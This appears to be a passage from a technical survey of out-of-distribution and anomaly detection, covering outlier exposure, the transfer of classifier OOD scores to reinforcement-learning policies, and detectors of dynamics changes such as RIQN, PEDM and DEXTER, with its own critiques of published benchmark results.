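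The choice of outliers therefore matters a lot. When Hendrycks and colleagues used normal images with added noise, the classifier memorised the noise and got no better at detecting anything else. Synthetic images from a generative network raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 88.1% to 89.6%, compared with 97.2% after further training on real outliers. Variety mattered more than quantity. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with CIFAR-100 classes as outliers, AUPR was 78.5% with ten classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50. A random 50,000 of the web images worked almost as well as the much larger sample. Giving extra weight to the most difficult outliers improved results on the hardest anomalies but made noise slightly harder to detect.

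These results fit Lee and Kang's later finding that a detector fitted to some OOD datasets can lose its advantage on a new one. Outlier exposure improves detection of anomalies that the training outliers cover, and a broad collection of outliers covers many anomalies. It doesn't guarantee detection of an anomaly that looks almost normal. The failure with added noise matters for sensor data because noise is the easiest fault to simulate, but training on it may do little to help a detector recognize a sensor that freezes.

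### Extra models and extra data in a comparison

Outlier exposure raised the AUROC of MSP on CIFAR-10 by 8.5 points, more than most new scores gain over MSP. A new detector that trains on outliers could therefore beat a plain baseline by a wide margin even if its score were no better. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the same score with and without outlier training. They also say their results aren't directly comparable with those of methods tuned to each kind of test anomaly. Ovadia and colleagues excluded methods that use a known OOD set because they thought a fair comparison would be difficult.

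Researchers should compare a new score with a baseline that uses the same networks, training data and outliers. For an ensemble method, the right baseline is a simple score averaged over an equally large ensemble. For example, a hypothetical detector that uses five ResNets and reaches an AUROC of 89.5% in Xia and Bouganis's test would beat the energy score of a single network (88.6%) but not the average energy score of five (90.2%).

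A comparison meant for choosing a system to use in practice can include any models or data the user could obtain, as long as it reports the resources they require. A company that builds its own models can train an ensemble and may have recordings of old faults. Someone who monitors another company's finished model may have neither, and then a retrained baseline would not help them choose.

An unequal comparison can still be informative when the method with fewer resources wins. If a baseline such as a plain energy score beats a detector that had five networks and a set of outliers, the extra resources didn't make that detector better than the baseline. The result doesn't show which score is better if the baseline wins with the extra resources.

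Training outliers, like tuning data, must differ in kind from the anomalies in the test, and the people running the system must be able to collect them beforehand. Both restrictions also apply to unlabelled data that contain OOD examples. A method's name may not reveal that it trains on outliers, since outlier exposure is also called "background modeling" and closely resembles semi-supervised anomaly detection, as Salehi and colleagues point out. In a simulator, where anyone can generate faults, a researcher could train both detectors on the same simulated faults and also report each detector's result without this outlier training.

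## Applying these scores to a trained policy

Most of the scores described so far need few code changes to work on a policy network, because many agents' networks map an observation to one number per action, just as a classifier maps an image to one number per class. Whether the scores still measure unfamiliarity depends on what those numbers mean, which differs between kinds of agent.

### What replaces the label, the logits and the features

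A softmax policy outputs a logit for each action and samples an action from the resulting probabilities. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common training algorithm, produces such policies when the agent has a fixed list of actions. A value network, such as a deep Q-network (DQN), outputs a Q-value for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest one. A continuous-action policy, such as one trained with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), outputs the action itself, for example the torque of a motor.

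| In a classifier | Softmax policy | Value network | Continuous-action policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class label | chosen action | action with the highest Q-value | none |
| Logits | action logits | none (Q-values are estimates of reward) | none |
| Class probabilities | action probabilities | none | none, or a density over actions |
| Features | last hidden layer | last hidden layer | last hidden layer |

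The action a policy chooses is a poor substitute for a class label. A person assigns a label such as "stop sign" to a photograph, but the action is the network's own output, and nobody has checked it. If two actions have Q-values of 1.00 and 0.99, slight noise in the observation can change which action the policy chooses, and so change the label.

MSP, maximum logit, energy and ODIN have close counterparts only in a softmax policy. A value network has no logits, and DDPG outputs nothing like a probability. Some continuous-action policies output a Gaussian and sample the action from it. The entropy of a Gaussian depends only on its standard deviation, which many implementations hold constant across observations. In those implementations, entropy is the same for every input, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

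Feature scores carry over more easily, since all three networks have a last hidden layer. Nearest-neighbour distance needs no labels and works unchanged. Mahalanobis distance with class means needs groups, which the chosen actions can supply in the first two cases. With continuous actions, a researcher has to pool all states into one Gaussian or define groups another way. ViM needs logits, so the published version works only with a softmax policy.

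Density and reconstruction scores work on the observation and don't need the policy, which makes them easy to transfer. But they also flag changes that don't affect the policy's actions.

An ensemble can be built for any agent that can be trained several times. Disagreement between the policies is hard to interpret, though, because two good policies can choose different actions in a familiar state. For example, one drone may pass a pillar on the left and another on the right, even if both have met that situation thousands of times. Disagreement between Q-values is a better measure, because each action in each state has only one correct value under optimal play. However, the spread of Q-values is in units of reward, so a 5% error is 5 where the expected reward is 100 and 0.1 where it is 2. States with large expected rewards may therefore look unfamiliar only because their Q-values are larger.

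Outlier exposure transfers worst to a trained policy. It trains a classifier to give all classes equal probability on outliers, which a user can read as uncertainty. A softmax policy samples its actions from its output probabilities, so an agent trained this way would act at random whenever it met an outlier.

### Two good actions, and rewards in larger units

Suppose the drone's softmax policy gives left and right a probability of 0.5 each in front of the pillar. MSP gives this familiar state the most anomalous score possible with two actions. In a state the drone never encountered in training, the policy might give one action a probability of 0.98, and MSP would score the state as familiar. Classifiers have the same problem with huskies and malamutes, but only for a few pairs of classes. In control tasks, near-ties between actions are common because one step rarely matters much. For example,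 a lander high above the pad can fire its engine now or a moment later with almost the same outcome.

The action probabilities also depend on the training settings. PPO often includes an entropy bonus to stop the policy from settling too early on one action. In a one-step problem with a bonus of weight $\alpha$, the best policy is the softmax of the action values divided by $\alpha$. With action values of 1.0 and 0.9, the larger probability is 0.731 if $\alpha$ is 0.1 and 0.99995 if $\alpha$ is 0.01, even though the state and the training experience are the same.

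With a value network, the units of the reward have a similar effect. Applying a softmax to the Q-values (1.0, 0.9) gives a maximum of 0.525. If the designer multiplies every reward by ten, the Q-values become (10, 9) and the maximum becomes 0.731. The agent still prefers the same action and has seen the same states, so familiarity hasn't changed. With two actions, the ranking of states by this score stays the same, but an alarm threshold set before the change is now wrong. With three or more actions, the ranking can change too, because multiplying the rewards by ten is equivalent to dividing the softmax temperature by ten.

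The largest Q-value, used in place of the largest logit, measures the agent's expected return. Suppose that in a gridworld the step that reaches the goal gives a reward of 100 and every other step gives −1. Without discounting, the best action is worth 100 next to the goal and 91 ten steps away. A maximum-logit score would therefore rank states farther from the goal as less familiar. The energy score would do the same, since it nearly equals the negative of the largest Q-value.

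*Energy-Based Transfer for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the energy score to decide whether a state is in-distribution for a policy. It rejects MSP, entropy and ODIN because softmax discards the size of the logits, so an unfamiliar state with large logits can get a sharply peaked distribution. This is a fair objection to MSP, but it also applies to energy, which rates an unfamiliar state with large logits as normal. Energy helps only when unfamiliar states produce small logits, and PPO's policy loss, like a classifier's training loss, doesn't determine the overall level of the logits. The paper supports energy's reliability by citing Liu and colleagues' results, which came from classifiers trained on labelled images.

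### Policy entropy on CoinRun

In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) tested an output score directly on softmax policies. The score is the entropy of the action probabilities, and higher entropy makes a state look more anomalous. They reason that a good policy usually does not act at random, so training should lower the entropy in the states the agent visits and leave it higher elsewhere.

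Sedlmeier and colleagues used CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles, chasms and enemies to reach a coin. The policy sees a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels. A generator produces the levels, which makes it easy to keep some of them out of training. In each of 40 runs, they trained a PPO policy on four levels for 2.5 million steps. They kept the eight policies that reached the maximum return. They counted states from the four training levels as in-distribution and states from newly generated levels as OOD. Each test set had about 10,000 states of each kind.

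They computed the entropy with the finished policy and with a copy saved after the first of about 150 updates. For comparison, they fitted an autoencoder and two detectors based on generative adversarial networks, SO-GAAL and MO-GAAL, to the in-distribution images.

| Score | Median AUROC over eight runs |
|---|---|
| Entropy of the finished policy | 0.63 |
| Entropy after the first update | 0.74 |
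| Autoencoder | 0.65 |
| SO-GAAL | 0.69 |
| MO-GAAL | 0.65 |

The finished policy did worst. Its AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.76 across runs, and Sedlmeier and colleagues call it unreliable. The early copy's AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.78.

This result fits poorly with the idea behind the score. Average entropy did fall during training, as Sedlmeier and colleagues had predicted, but after one update the policy has barely begun to learn which actions are good, so the early copy can't be detecting the certainty that comes from having mastered a state. They suggest that the early layers first learn general features of the images and later concentrate on what helps the agent earn reward. That is plausible and would fit the classifier results, where features often leave out whatever the task doesn't require, but they hadn't tested it. A nearly untrained network might also respond to simple differences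 in the images, which a comparison with a completely untrained network could have revealed.

The choice of OOD data makes this a hard test for every score. A new CoinRun level uses the same kinds of object as the old ones, and a policy may play it well. Sedlmeier and colleagues say it would be extremely valuable to separate states the policy can generalise to from those it can't. Their labels don't do this, so an alarm on a level the agent would have finished counts as a correct detection. AUROC also leaves out information an operator might want, such as the fact that in one run the autoencoder caught more than 40% of the OOD states with no false alarms.

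### How uncertain is the value network?

*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which comes from the same research group, takes value networks and scores a state by the variance of the predicted Q-values. It compares three ways to get several predictions:

- Monte Carlo concrete dropout works like ordinary dropout at test time, but the network learns the dropout rate for each layer. The experiments used 40 or 80 passes.
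- The bootstrap network has ten output heads on top of shared hidden layers. Each head sees each training example with a probability of 0.7, or in another version sees all of them.
- The third design adds the output of a fixed, untrained network to each head. The trained part has to cancel these additions where there are data, and elsewhere they should keep the heads apart.

The tests used two environments whose layout could be changed in steps from the training layout. One was a gridworld of two rooms, 12 cells wide and 4 high. In training, the agent started on the left and the goal was on the right, and seven further configurations gradually swapped these positions. The other was a version of LunarLander with a movable landing pad. The pad stayed in the upper left during training and shifted towards the lower right over five configurations.

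The two designs with heads worked, and detection generally improved as the layout moved further from training. The design with fixed random additions had the best result, an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.903 on the most distant LunarLander layout. Concrete dropout failed, with F1 scores that varied widely and had no clear relation to the size of the change. Increasing the number of passes from 40 to 80 helped only somewhat. In the gridworld, the gap between the heads' variance on changed and unchanged layouts grew during training, but with dropout it did not.

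Like precision, F1 depends on the proportion of test states that are OOD. The test pooled the states from 30 episodes per configuration, and episodes can differ in length when the agent does badly. If 80% of the pooled states were OOD, a detector that flagged every state would score 0.889, close to the best result. If half were OOD, it would score 0.667. The threshold was the mean variance on in-distribution data plus one standard deviation. If the variances were normally distributed, this threshold would flag about 16% of in-distribution states.

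A more serious problem is that the modified LunarLander includes the pad's coordinates in every observation. The centre of the pad lay between 2 and 5 on the horizontal axis in training, and between 7 and 10 in the most distant configuration. These ranges don't overlap, so a program that stored the smallest and largest coordinates seen in training would catch every OOD state in that configuration without a false alarm. The experiment shows that disagreement between heads responds to unfamiliar input and that concrete dropout didn't do so reliably. But it compared only variants of one method, with no simple baseline, so it doesn't show that detecting a moved pad requires ten heads.

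### Changed physics and corrupted frames

The benchmark of Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro covers a wider set of anomalies. In CartPole, where a DQN agent balances a pole on a moving cart, they changed gravity, the pole's length and mass, the cart's mass and the force of each push to between a tenth and ten times the default. They made similar changes to Pendulum, where a DDPG agent swings up a pole with a continuous torque. In Pong, which another DQN agent plays from images, they corrupted the frames with noise, motion blur or coarse pixels but left the game itself unchanged. They then tested the detectors on the versions in which the trained agent failed.

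Selecting the versions on which a network fails is a sensible way to decide what a detector should flag, and CoinRun's labels are not based on failure. But different networks fail on different versions, so the reported results often compare two methods on different changes.

The methods were an ensemble, dropout and DropConnect, which sets random weights to zero instead of random activations. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro ran five trials and put the best AUROC of the five in their main tables, with the means in an appendix. The difference is large:

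| Change | Method | Best of five | Mean of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, pole 4 times as long | Ensemble | 0.993 | 0.883 |
| CartPole, pole 4 times as long | DropConnect | 0.987 | 0.880 |
| CartPole, gravity 10 times as strong | Ensemble | 0.833 | 0.772 |
| CartPole, gravity 8 times as strong | DropConnect | 0.992 | 0.824 |
| CartPole, a quarter of the force | Dropout | 0.780 | 0.712 |
| Pendulum, gravity 5 times as strong | Dropout | 0.727 | 0.661 |
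| Pendulum, pole 5 times as long | DropConnect | 0.726 | 0.636 |
| Pendulum, pole a tenth as long | Ensemble | 0.619 | about 0.60 |

The paper concludes that ensembles are the best of the three methods, but its CartPole results give this little support. The longer pole is the only change in the table on which both leading methods were tested. Their means there differ by 0.003, and the standard deviations between trials are 0.064 and 0.089. The ensemble was somewhat more consistent, which matters to someone who will train only one system. On Pendulum, dropout did better than the ensemble.

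The Pong comparison included only the ensemble and DropConnect. The ensemble did much better on motion blur, with a best AUROC of 0.910 against 0.707 at the mildest level reported, but DropConnect did better on the milder noise (0.699 against 0.647). The ensemble's AUROC fell to 0.841 at the strongest blur level. A corruption that removes detail may leave an image on which the networks agree, so disagreement doesn't necessarily grow with the severity of a fault.

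DQN agents got higher scores than DDPG agents. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro suggest that the algorithm affects detection, but say this needs more experiments. DDPG ran only on Pendulum, so the task could explain the difference just as well.

Changing the length of the pole affects observations less directly than blurring a frame does. A CartPole observation contains the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, but not the pole's length. The detector can pick up a longer pole only through its effects, such as angles and speeds that the agent rarely met in training. It therefore responds to the agent's difficulty in controlling the pole, and might miss a change that the agent handled well. Because the benchmark includes only failures, it can't show how often that happens.

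### One Gaussian per action

In *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang and colleagues adapt Mahalanobis distance to policies for Atari games by treating each action as a class:

1. Run the trained policy and record a feature vector $f(x)$ for every state, together with the action the policy chose.
2. For each action $a$, fit a Gaussian to the features of the states in which the policy chose it, with mean $\mu_a$ and covariance $\Sigma_a$.
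3. Score a new state by its squared distance to the nearest Gaussian:

$$s(x) = \min_a D_a(x), \qquad D_a(x) = (f(x) - \mu_a)^\top \Sigma_a^{-1} (f(x) - \mu_a)$$

4. Raise an alarm if the score exceeds a quantile of the chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of features.

For a state drawn from action $a$'s own Gaussian, $D_a$ is a sum of squared independent standard Gaussians, so it follows a chi-squared distribution. The 95% quantile is 5.99 for two features and 67.5 for fifty. Using this quantile as the threshold is appealing because it can be looked up in a table and requires no examples of anomalies.

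The score takes the minimum over all actions, though, and the minimum doesn't follow a chi-squared distribution. The threshold still holds in one direction. If $a^*$ is the action whose Gaussian produced the state, the minimum can't exceed $D_{a^*}$, so

$$P\left(\min_a D_a(x) > \tau\right) \le P\left(D_{a^*}(x) > \tau\right) = 0.05$$

The false-alarm rate is therefore at most 5%, and it may be much lower. For example, suppose a single feature has variance 1 and a mean of 0 for "left" and 2 for "right". The threshold on the squared distance is 3.84, which corresponds to 1.96 standard deviations. A "left" state at 2.5 is too far from its own mean, but it raises no alarm because it is only 0.5 from the "right" mean. Nearly all false alarms on "left" states come from values below −1.96, so the rate is about 2.5%. For the same reason, the test misses anomalies near the wrong action's mean.

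This assumes that the features for each action are Gaussian and that the estimated mean and covariance are right, and either assumption may be wrong. An agent may fire the left engine to correct a tilt high up and again to line up with the pad just before landing, which would give that action two clusters of features. Features that come directly from a ReLU are never negative and are often exactly zero, so they can't be Gaussian. If the real distribution has heavier tails than the fitted one, the false-alarm rate can rise above 5%, and the inequality no longer bounds it.

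The second version of the score uses a robust estimate of the mean and covariance, which limits the influence of outliers. Suppose 19 readings have mean 0 and variance 1, and a glitch adds one reading of 20. The ordinary estimates of the mean and variance become 1 and about 20. A new reading of 6 then has a squared distance of only 1.25 and is easily accepted as normal. Without the glitch, its squared distance would be 36. Robust estimates are useful when the recordings of normal operation may not be clean, but they may also discard rare states that are legitimate.

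Zhang and colleagues tested the detector on random noise, adversarially altered frames and frames from other games. Frames from other games are very far from the training data, and average colour alone might distinguish some pairs of games. The first version of the paper, from 2021, reports accuracy for PPO policies on six Atari games. Half of each test set was normal, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy at a single threshold combines false alarms and missed outliers into one figure. If 5% of normal states cause false alarms, an accuracy of 70% means the detector catches only 45% of the outliers.

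In a revised and retitled version, *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) call the method MDX and add tests on classical control tasks and autonomous driving. Some stored copies still show the 2021 text, so it is worth checking a copy's title before quoting its numbers.

The revision also uses conformal inference to add a threshold that doesn't depend on the Gaussian assumption. In its simplest form, this method sorts the scores of held-out normal states and uses one of them as the threshold. If the threshold is the 950th-lowest of 999 scores, a new normal state has a 5% chance of exceeding it, whatever the distribution of the features. This guarantee holds only if the new state is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that their order carries no information. Successive states of one episode don't meet this condition.

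### Unfamiliar actions in offline training

Reinforcement-learning papers also use "OOD detection" for a different task. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions without trying new actions. Its value network may badly overestimate the value of an action that doesn't appear in the recordings, and training then steers the policy towards that action. The detector must therefore identify actions that are unusual for the given state, such as turning the wheel hard on a straight motorway. This differs from detecting an OOD state, such as a road that the camera shows as a smear, where the agent may still take a familiar action like braking.

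Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalization*, use a diffusion model to flag such actions. The model learns to recover recorded actions from noisy copies, given the state. To score an action $a_0$ in state $x$, their method, DOSER, adds Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$, denoises the result in a single step and measures the error:

$$s(x, a_0) = \lVert a_0 - g(a_0 + \sigma\epsilon,\ \sigma,\ x) \rVert$$

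where $g$ is the denoising network and $\epsilon$ is random noise. The threshold is a percentile of the errors on the recorded data. A second diffusion model does the same for states.

Unlike a single Gaussian, this model can represent several distinct habits. Suppose that in front of the pillar, half the recorded actions were −1 (left) and half +1 (right). A single Gaussian fitted to them would have its mean at 0, which leads straight into the pillar, and that action would score as the most normal. With $\sigma = 0.3$ and a random draw that adds 0.1, the action 0 becomes 0.1. An ideal denoiser turns this into 0.80, so the error is 0.80. The same draw turns the action +1 into 1.1, which the denoiser returns to 1, so the error is almost 0.

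The result depends on the amount of noise. With $\sigma = 3$ and the same draw, the noise is 1.0, which hides the two habits, so the denoiser stays close to the overall average. The error is 0.11 for the action 0 and 0.78 for the action +1, which reverses the ranking. Wang and colleagues draw the noise level at random from the training schedule and report that several levels make the score more robust. A comparison that uses this score as a baseline should state the noise levels, because they can change the outcome.

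In a one-dimensional navigation task, the diffusion error separated recorded from unrecorded combinations of position and step more reliably than an ensemble, dropout or a variational autoencoder did. The main evidence is a set of maps of the scores rather than a table of AUROCs. Wang and colleagues say the ensemble failed because it mixes noise in the data with lack of knowledge. A simpler explanation may be that their ensemble predicts the next state. If that state is just the position plus the step, all the members can learn the addition and will agree even about unrecorded steps. Such an ensemble measures how predictable an action's outcome is rather than how common the action is in the data.

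Most of DOSER's results concern the policies it trains. When an action looks unfamiliar, DOSER predicts the next state and penalises the action if that state is also unfamiliar or has a lower value than the best familiar action would lead to. Otherwise, the action earns a bonus. On nine standard locomotion datasets, the average normalised return was 93.2, compared with 93.0 for the best earlier method in the table and 91.6 for a version of DOSER that penalised every flagged action equally. These returns are good, but they don't measure how many anomalies a detector would catch in a deployed agent. The action score wouldn't be suitable for that purpose. The state score might be, but it would have to be tested on observation faults.

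Neither score would detect a change in gravity at first, because the lander would pass through familiar states and choose its usual actions in them. Only the state that followed each action would differ from what the original gravity would produce. DOSER trains a network to predict the next state, but it uses the predictions to evaluate actions during training and never compares them with the states that followed.

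## Detecting changes in dynamics and in the order of observations

A delayed sensor can leave each individual observation looking normal, because each reading was correct a moment earlier. A change in gravity can also leave individual observations looking normal. To catch such faults, a detector has to compare each observation with earlier ones, and sometimes with the agent's actions. Some detectors built for reinforcement learning measure a model's error in predicting the next observation. Others look for unusual patterns in the last few observations.

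### Observation faults and dynamics changes

An observation fault changes what the agent observes but not how the environment behaves, as when a speed sensor reads 20% too high. A dynamics change alters how the next state depends on the current state and action, for example by making gravity stronger. Nasvytis and colleagues call observation faults "sensory anomalies" and dynamics changes "semantic anomalies", although for classifiers a "semantic shift" means new classes.

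Both can happen at once. In an example from the same paper, a hailstorm spoils a self-driving car's camera images and also makes the road slippery. Even a pure observation fault soon changes the real trajectory, because the policy acts on the false readings. For example, if the speed sensor reads too high, the agent brakes too early.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2023), Haider, Roscher and colleagues count motor faults as dynamics changes because the environment then responds differently to the same command. They use the term OOD only for severe dynamics changes and don't expect an alarm for a change too small to affect the policy's performance.

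### A fault that no single observation reveals

Suppose a machine has two states, A and B. In training, it stays in its current state with probability 0.1 at each step and otherwise switches to the other. After a fault, it stays with probability 0.9. Switching is equally likely in both directions, so the machine spends half its time in each state before and after the fault.

A score that depends only on the current state has one value for A and one for B. Because both states remain equally common, normal and faulty data have the same distribution of scores, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. This is true of Mahalanobis distance, energy, density and any other score for single observations, regardless of the amount of training data.

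A detector can instead score each transition by its improbability in training:

$$s = -\log p(\text{next state} \mid \text{current state})$$

Staying put scores 2.30 and switching scores 0.11. A random faulty transition scores higher than a random normal one if the faulty machine stays put and the normal one switches, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The scores tie if both stay put or both switch, which happens with probability 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. Ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

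Some faults can't be detected even from the complete sequence of states. Suppose an agent commands a machine to stay or switch at random, and the machine executes 90% of commands correctly in training but only 10% after a fault. The machine stays half the time in both cases, so the sequences of states have the same distribution. Scoring each next state by how improbable it is given the current state and the action again gives an AUROC of 0.90.

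### Danesh and Fern's benchmark and predictor

In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) built a benchmark from seven simulated tasks: Acrobot, CartPole, LunarLander and four walking or running robots. For each task, they trained a policy and recorded 10,000 normal episodes, plus 1,000 episodes for each of eight anomalies. Each anomaly begins at a random step and lasts until the episode ends.

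Four of the anomalies are observation faults: independent noise, readings that drop to zero, readings multiplied by a constant, and noise that grows over time, which Danesh and Fern call sensor drift. The other four are dynamics changes: wind from the left, wind from the right, altered gravity, and altered body parts or engine power. Danesh and Fern kept the anomalies mild because one that makes a robot fall over at once is trivial to detect. On CartPole, the average return fell from 500 to between 405 and 448.

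Their detector is a recurrent implicit quantile network, or RIQN. It works as follows:

1. For each feature of the observation, train a network to predict the distribution of the next value from all the earlier ones. A recurrent layer stores information from earlier steps. The network learns the quantiles of the distribution, so evaluating it at random quantiles gives random samples of the next value.
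2. Train five such models with different starting weights and settings.
3. At each step, draw eight samples from every model, 40 in all.
4. Score the actual observation $o_t$ by its average distance from the samples:

$$s_t = \frac{1}{40}\sum_{i=1}^{40} \lVert o_t - \hat o_t^{(i)} \rVert_1$$

For example, if three samples of the lander's height are 9.8, 10.0 and 10.1, a reading of 10.0 scores 0.1 and a reading of 12.0 scores 2.03.

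RIQN can also predict 10 or 20 steps ahead by using its own samples as inputs. This made it better at detecting sensor drift, which barely changes anything in one step, but worse at detecting a reading that drops to zero. RIQN doesn't receive the agent's actions. That matters little if the policy always takes the same action in the same situation, but RIQN would miss the machine that stops responding to random commands.

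Danesh and Fern compared RIQN with a version that averages its samples at each step, a recurrent network that makes a single prediction, and a random forest. All of these predict the next observation, and none is a version of a classifier method. Averaging their one-step results over the seven tasks gives these AUROCs in per cent:

| Model | Observation faults | Dynamics changes |
|---|---|---|
| RIQN | 95.8 | 82.9 |
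| RIQN with averaged samples | 97.4 | 82.3 |
| Single-prediction recurrent network | 97.5 | 77.8 |
| Random forest | 84.4 | 77.4 |

Dynamics changes were harder to detect, although they tended to reduce the agents' reward more. RIQN's average on observation faults is low because of an odd result on Walker2D, where it has an AUROC of 74.0% and the random forest, usually the weakest model, has 99.6%. The four Walker2D values would fit the pattern of the other tasks if they were printed in reverse order.

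Replacing RIQN's recurrent layer with a window of past observations lowered its average AUROC on Acrobot from 89.0% to 78.3%. Using five models instead of one added 3 to 8 points, depending on the task. But with a cumulative-sum alarm, RIQN flagged 7 to 17% of normal steps, which Danesh and Fern consider far too many for practical use.

### PEDM and the closest prediction

Haider and colleagues also use prediction error, but their model receives the action. They call it a probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, or PEDM:

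1. Run the trained policy for 50 normal episodes and record every transition. Set aside a tenth of the episodes for choosing a threshold.
2. Train five networks, each on a different random resample of the transitions. From a state $x_t$ and an action $a_t$, each network predicts a mean and a variance for every coordinate of the next state.
3. At each step, draw 200 possible next states from each network, 1,000 in all.
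4. Compute the mean squared error of every sample over the $D$ coordinates and keep the smallest:

$$s_t = \min_{i} \frac{1}{D} \lVert x_{t+1} - \hat x_{t+1}^{(i)} \rVert^2$$

Because the score is the minimum error over the samples, one good prediction is enough to make a transition look normal. Suppose the lander sometimes bounces on touchdown, so the samples of its next vertical speed are −1, 0 and 1. If it bounces and the actual speed is 1, the squared errors are 4, 1 and 0. In mid-air the speed is easier to predict, and the samples are −0.1, 0 and 0.1. If a fault there makes the speed 0.5, the squared errors are 0.36, 0.25 and 0.16. The average error is 1.67 for the normal bounce and 0.26 for the fault, so averaging would make the bounce look more abnormal than the fault. The minimum error is 0 for the bounce and 0.16 for the fault, which ranks them correctly.

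Taking the minimum can also hide a fault. If a fault at touchdown produced a speed of 1, it would also score 0. With enough samples, any outcome would be close to at least one of them, but Haider and colleagues did not encounter this problem with 1,000 samples.

They tested PEDM on CartPole, HalfCheetah (a running robot) and two robot arms, Pusher and Reacher. The faults were changes in body mass, a constant force on one body part, and actions that were scaled, shifted or made noisy. Severe faults changed the original values by up to 100%, and minor ones by 1%. These are the AUROCs for severe faults for some of the detectors:

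| Detector | CartPole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single Gaussian | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Nearest neighbours on transitions | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| RIQN | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Recurrent network with actions | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Spread of PEDM's samples | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
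| PEDM | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The full comparison also included a mixture of Gaussians, an isolation forest and a recurrent network without actions. None of the baselines is a faithful version of a classifier method. The single Gaussian ranks inputs in the same order as Mahalanobis distance to one overall mean, but it has no class means and doesn't use a network's features. The nearest-neighbour detector searches the recorded data rather than a policy's features. The policies output continuous actions, so there was no softmax probability to test.

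CartPole shows most clearly why the action matters. The policy was robust enough to correct even severe faults, so reward fell by only 2% and the states stayed in the range seen during training. Detectors that used only states therefore had little to detect, but PEDM could detect that each push had the wrong effect. On HalfCheetah, nearest neighbours on transitions, which needs no neural network, did as well as PEDM. A new detector for dynamics changes should also have to beat that baseline.

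The spread of the samples, the closest of these scores to ensemble disagreement, did much worse than their error. Haider and colleagues suspect that the networks often make similar, overconfident mistakes after a fault. Disagreement doesn't depend on the state that actually follows, so it stays low if all five networks predict the old effect of a push.

For minor faults, PEDM's AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.58, and the isolation forest's was as low as 0.23 on CartPole. A value so far below 0.5 means that the isolation forest usually gave faulty steps lower anomaly scores than clean ones. CartPole episodes begin with a short phase in which the agent steadies the pole, and the states in this phase are rare in the training data. In the test episodes, this phase comes before the fault, so its states count as clean but get high anomaly scores. PEDM is less affected because the early movements are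 rare but fairly predictable.

Haider and colleagues also ran PEDM on Danesh and Fern's four observation faults. Its average AUROC was higher than RIQN's published average on three tasks and lower on four. Drift was the hardest fault to detect, with an AUROC of 0.57 on CartPole. Haider and colleagues couldn't reproduce RIQN's published results, so its poor scores in the table above may reflect an implementation problem. They describe Danesh and Fern's benchmark as adding only observation noise, but it also includes four dynamics changes.

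### DEXTER and the noise tests

PEDM scores one transition at a time. Nasvytis and colleagues argue that this misses faults that persist, such as a smudged lens, if each step looks nearly normal. Their detector, DEXTER, looks for patterns in the last ten states:

1. Cut the normal recordings into windows of ten steps.
2. For each coordinate of the state, compute hundreds of statistics of each window, such as its median, its number of peaks, its autocorrelations and its Fourier spectrum.
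3. Fit one isolation forest per coordinate to these statistics.
4. In use, score the latest window with every forest and average the results.

An isolation forest is a set of trees, each of which repeatedly picks a statistic at random and splits the data at a random value between that statistic's minimum and maximum. Unusual points end up alone after few splits, so points with short paths through the trees get high anomaly scores. With the values 1, 2, 3 and 20, the first split separates 20 from the rest with probability 17/19.

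To test DEXTER, Nasvytis and colleagues added random noise to the environments and then changed its order over time:

$$Y_t = \phi_1 Y_{t-1} + \phi_2 Y_{t-2} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $Y_t$ is the noise at step $t$ and $\varepsilon_t$ is a new random value. At first $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are both zero, so the noise is independent from step to step. From a random step onwards, either $\phi_1$ is nonzero and each value resembles the one before (1-step correlation), or $\phi_2$ is nonzero and each value resembles the one two steps back (2-step correlation). The size of the noise stays the same. The agents trained with light, medium or strong independent noise, which reduced their reward by about 1, 25 or 50% respectively.

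The tests apply the noise in three ways. In ARTS, the agent observes only noise. In ARNO, the noise corrupts the agent's observations, which simulates an observation fault. In ARNS, the noise alters the state before each transition, which simulates a change in dynamics. The comparison included PEDM and two changepoint detectors from statistics, OCD and a method by Chan, which test for shifts in a stream of data. Each cell gives the AUROC for 1-step and then 2-step correlation.

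| Test | Noise | OCD | Chan | PEDM | DEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTS | single level | 0.79 / 0.77 | 0.64 / 0.64 | 0.51 / 0.50 | 0.89 / 0.83 |
| ARNO, CartPole | light | 0.67 / 0.69 | 0.69 / 0.68 | 0.55 / 0.62 | 0.81 / 0.85 |
| | medium | 0.76 / 0.72 | 0.72 / 0.75 | 0.60 / 0.51 | 0.89 / 0.90 |
| | strong | 0.78 / 0.73 | 0.75 / 0.73 | 0.60 / 0.55 | 0.93 / 0.90 |
| ARNO, Acrobot | light | 0.64 / 0.65 | 0.62 / 0.59 | 0.57 / 0.54 | 0.74 / 0.71 |
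| | medium | 0.75 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.71 | 0.52 / 0.54 | 0.96 / 0.91 |
| | strong | 0.80 / 0.79 | 0.86 / 0.77 | 0.50 / 0.53 | 0.99 / 0.95 |
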